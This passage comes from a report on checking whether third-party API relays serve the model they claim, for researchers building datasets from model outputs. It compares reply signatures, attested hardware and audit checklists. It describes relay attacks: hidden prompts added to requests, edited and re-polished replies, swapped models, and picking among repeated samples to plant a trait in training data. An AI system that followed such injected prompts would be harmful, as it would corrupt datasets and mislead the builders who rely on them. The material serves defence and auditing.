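Song's system also checks only samples, but it works with models as companies normally serve them. At its default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. If a relay later edited the reply, the proof would fail because it applies only to the exact original.

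### A valid signature on the wrong request

Suppose a relay adds an instruction to praise some company before the builder's question. The genuine model answers, and its developer signs the reply. If the signature covers only the reply, it is still valid even though the added instruction has corrupted the row.

Luo and colleagues also demonstrated a relay that altered a reply and then sent it back to the same model to smooth the wording. The equality test rejected only 54.2 percent of these polished replies, compared with 90 percent when the relay had tampered with the request. The smoothed text is the model's output, so a developer that signed only the reply would sign it too.

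If the developer's signature also covers the request, the builder can detect both tricks. The developer signs a hash of the request it received, and the builder compares that with a hash of the request they sent. The hashes differ if the reseller used either trick. The table applies this test to each mechanism.

| Mechanism | Evidence of which model ran | Protects the request | Protects the reply | If a relay adds a hidden prompt |
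|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on the reply only | Developer's word | No | Yes | Check passes |
| Signature on request and reply | Developer's word | Yes | Yes | Check fails |
| sign-c | Developer's word | Yes | Tool calls and stop reason only | Check fails if the hash covers the system prompt |
| Sealed relay | Developer's word | Yes | Yes | Operator has no way to add one |
| Model in attested hardware | Hash of the weights | Only if the builder encrypts to the enclave | Same condition | Check passes without that encryption |
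| Proof of inference | Committed weights | Yes | Yes, with gaps in some systems | Check fails |

An honest relay may also need to change a request, for example to convert its format, and this changes the hash. *AEX* (2026) handles this with a chain of signed records in which each trusted intermediary states what it changed. The builder can then see that a relay converted the format or added 4,000 tokens. But the scheme relies on intermediaries that the customer already trusts, and the paper states that a valid chain doesn't rule out a hidden prompt or prove that particular weights ran.

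The developer may have a hidden prompt of its own. Song's design includes this prompt in the public commitment, so the developer can't change it unnoticed, though customers still can't read it.

A relay could also send the builder's exact question ten times and return the genuine reply that best suits its purpose. A simple signature over request and reply would be valid for all ten. This would cost the relay ten times as much, which makes it unattractive to a discount seller but perhaps not to someone who wants to plant a trait. *Sable* prevents it by deriving the model's random choices from a number the customer supplies, so each request has only one valid answer. The operator of a sealed relay can't read the answers, so it has no basis for choosing among them.

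### What developers offer now

Luo and colleagues wrote in 2026 that providers attach no verifiable integrity tags to their replies. In November, Anthropic wrote that users cannot currently check whether a response came from the model a developer claims. No major developer is known to sign whole replies.

When Claude reasons before answering, Anthropic's API can return a separate thinking block with a signature field. As Anthropic's documentation described it in 2025, the signature lets the company's servers confirm that Claude wrote the thinking when a program sends the block back in a later turn. The signature doesn't cover the final answer, and customers can't verify it themselves. A relay could therefore return a genuine thinking block with an edited answer.

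According to noze, the evidence companies can show an auditor today consists of logs. Amazon Bedrock can record a customer's requests and replies if the customer turns this on. Such a log helps a builder who has their own Bedrock account, but the log of a reseller's account belongs to the reseller.

Some smaller services, including OpenGradient, RedPill and Phala, already run gateways on attested hardware, according to Xie and colleagues. These gateways convert or otherwise process requests inside the enclave, so they have far more code to inspect than Xie and colleagues' relay. OpenGradient's gateway has 10,434 lines and the relay has 1,236, counted the same way.

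### What a builder can do alone

Buying directly from the developer, or through a documented cloud channel, removes the reseller, but the example dataset then costs $2,750 instead of $275. Buying directly also doesn't reveal whether the developer has silently updated the model or altered its answers because it suspects copying. Builders whom the developer refuses to serve can't use this option.

A dataset builder who runs an open-weight model on their own or rented computers knows which weights generated the data, because they loaded them. The builder pays for the hardware and still has to record the serving program and its settings, which can change the answers. This method can't produce data from GPT or Claude.

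For builders who use a relay anyway, Zhang and colleagues recommend a check in four stages and advise avoiding any endpoint that fails one of them:

1. Send at least 24 LLMmap questions. The endpoint fails if the best match is a different model, or if its distance from the reference is more than 1.25 times the official endpoint's.
2. Run the equality test at a significance level chosen in advance, such as 5 percent.
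3. Run a benchmark in at least three separate sessions. The endpoint fails if the standard deviation of its accuracy exceeds 5 percent, or if the standard deviation of its response time exceeds 15 percent of the average.
4. Check who operates the service and whether the business has a registration.

The benchmark costs more than the questions, which are cheap. GPT-5's answers to GPQA cost $14.84 at OpenAI's prices in an early part of the audit. The first two stages also need official answers for comparison, which a blocked builder can't buy.

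Judging by Zhang and colleagues' results, 14 of the 24 resold endpoints would fail the first stage. Reseller E's Gemini-2.5-flash would pass it, and would pass the second if the builder tested on AIME or GPQA, even though it answered only 37 percent of the medical questions correctly. The accuracy check in the third stage might miss it too, because that check measures only how much the scores vary between sessions. A builder should also measure how far they fall below the official score.

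The limit on response time may be too strict. In Xie and colleagues' tests, the wait for the first token varied by hundreds of milliseconds between requests to the same provider, and whole requests typically took about a second. An honest endpoint could easily fail if the builder applied the limit to single requests. Applied strictly, the procedure would rule out most shadow APIs, since the fourth stage alone would exclude at least the 15 of 17 services that individuals ran.

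Zhang and colleagues also want researchers to repeat a few of the questions every day or every few thousand requests. A job of 100,000 requests with a check every 4,000 would include 25 checks. If each check had LLMmap's 3 percent false alarm rate and the errors were independent, a relay serving the right model would have a 53 percent chance of failing at least once. A builder would do better to repeat a failed check before discarding any data. A relay that can detect the questions can still pass the checks by answering them with the right model.

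Their checklist for publication includes the full address of the endpoint, the claimed model version, the date of access, the price tier and the test results. They also ask researchers to keep and release every raw reply with its model name, response time, token counts and any log probabilities. At 1,500 tokens per example, the text would take up about 600 megabytes, so storage costs almost nothing. The archive records what the builder received but can't establish which model wrote it. It is mainly useful later, when someone exposes the relay or publishes a better test and others want to re-examine the data.

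Re-querying 1,000 randomly chosen rows through an official account would add $27.50, though it will usually miss an edit to a few dozen rows.

The relay checks work best for builders who could have bought everything through the official API but chose the relay to save money. They can spend about $50 on comparison replies from the official API and still keep most of the discount. Filtering the finished data is a poor substitute for these checks because a planted trait can survive it.

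### Who would adopt these measures?

Cai and colleagues regard adoption by providers as the main barrier to attested hardware, and signatures and sealed relays face the same barrier. A reseller that swaps models or sells logs would lose that income if it could no longer read or alter the text. A developer that bans resale has little reason to make resold replies trustworthy. Signatures could also hurt the developer, because a relay could use them to prove to a rival lab that its logs contain real Claude output, and charge more for the logs.

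Luo and colleagues reply that signing needs very little cooperation. A developer needs only one key pair to sign all its replies, and it could put each signature in a header that older software ignores. Its customers would be protected as soon as it started, whatever other developers did. This answers the complaint about the burden of signing, but doesn't address the possibility that a developer may want resold data to remain unverifiable.

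Xie and colleagues' proposal does not involve the developer. They argue that an honest operator could use attestation to stand out, and that organisations could refuse any relay that lacks it. This is persuasive for a company's internal gateway or a disclosed aggregator, which have lawful accounts and a reputation to protect. A relay that runs on stolen keys is unlikely to publish signed builds in a public log. A relay that passes requests through a coding product also couldn't meet the sealed design's requirement to forward them unchanged.

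Zhang and colleagues compare the trade to a market for lemons, in which buyers can't recognise quality and so won't pay for it. Several resellers already display "model verification passed" badges on their price pages. These badges are free to display, so sellers have no reason to pay for an attestation if customers accept a badge instead.

Developers have some reason to act, since customers may blame them for a substitute's bad answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest cheaper academic access, sponsored research accounts, and partnerships in which co-authors in supported countries run the official queries. They also propose a small public service that would let anyone check an endpoint's identity. These ideas would reduce demand for relays without requiring relay operators to change their practices.

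### Rules on naming the endpoint

Zhang and colleagues call on conferences to tell reviewers to treat an undisclosed or unverified third-party endpoint as a reproducibility risk, much like a dataset of unknown origin. A search found no such rules at conferences, dataset hosts or regulators.

Such a rule would affect many papers. In published code from the 2024 ICLR and ACL conferences, Zhang and colleagues found 92 projects that called language models through an API, 21 of which used at least one shadow API. They eventually traced 187 papers to such services, and 116 of those had passed peer review. A conference or dataset host could search every submission's code for resellers' addresses, as the researchers did.

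A rule would work less well for datasets released without code, because only the builder knows which address the program used. Builders who breached the developer's terms also have a reason to hide it. Zhang and colleagues don't treat using a shadow API as misconduct in itself, and builders would probably answer more honestly if the rule didn't either.
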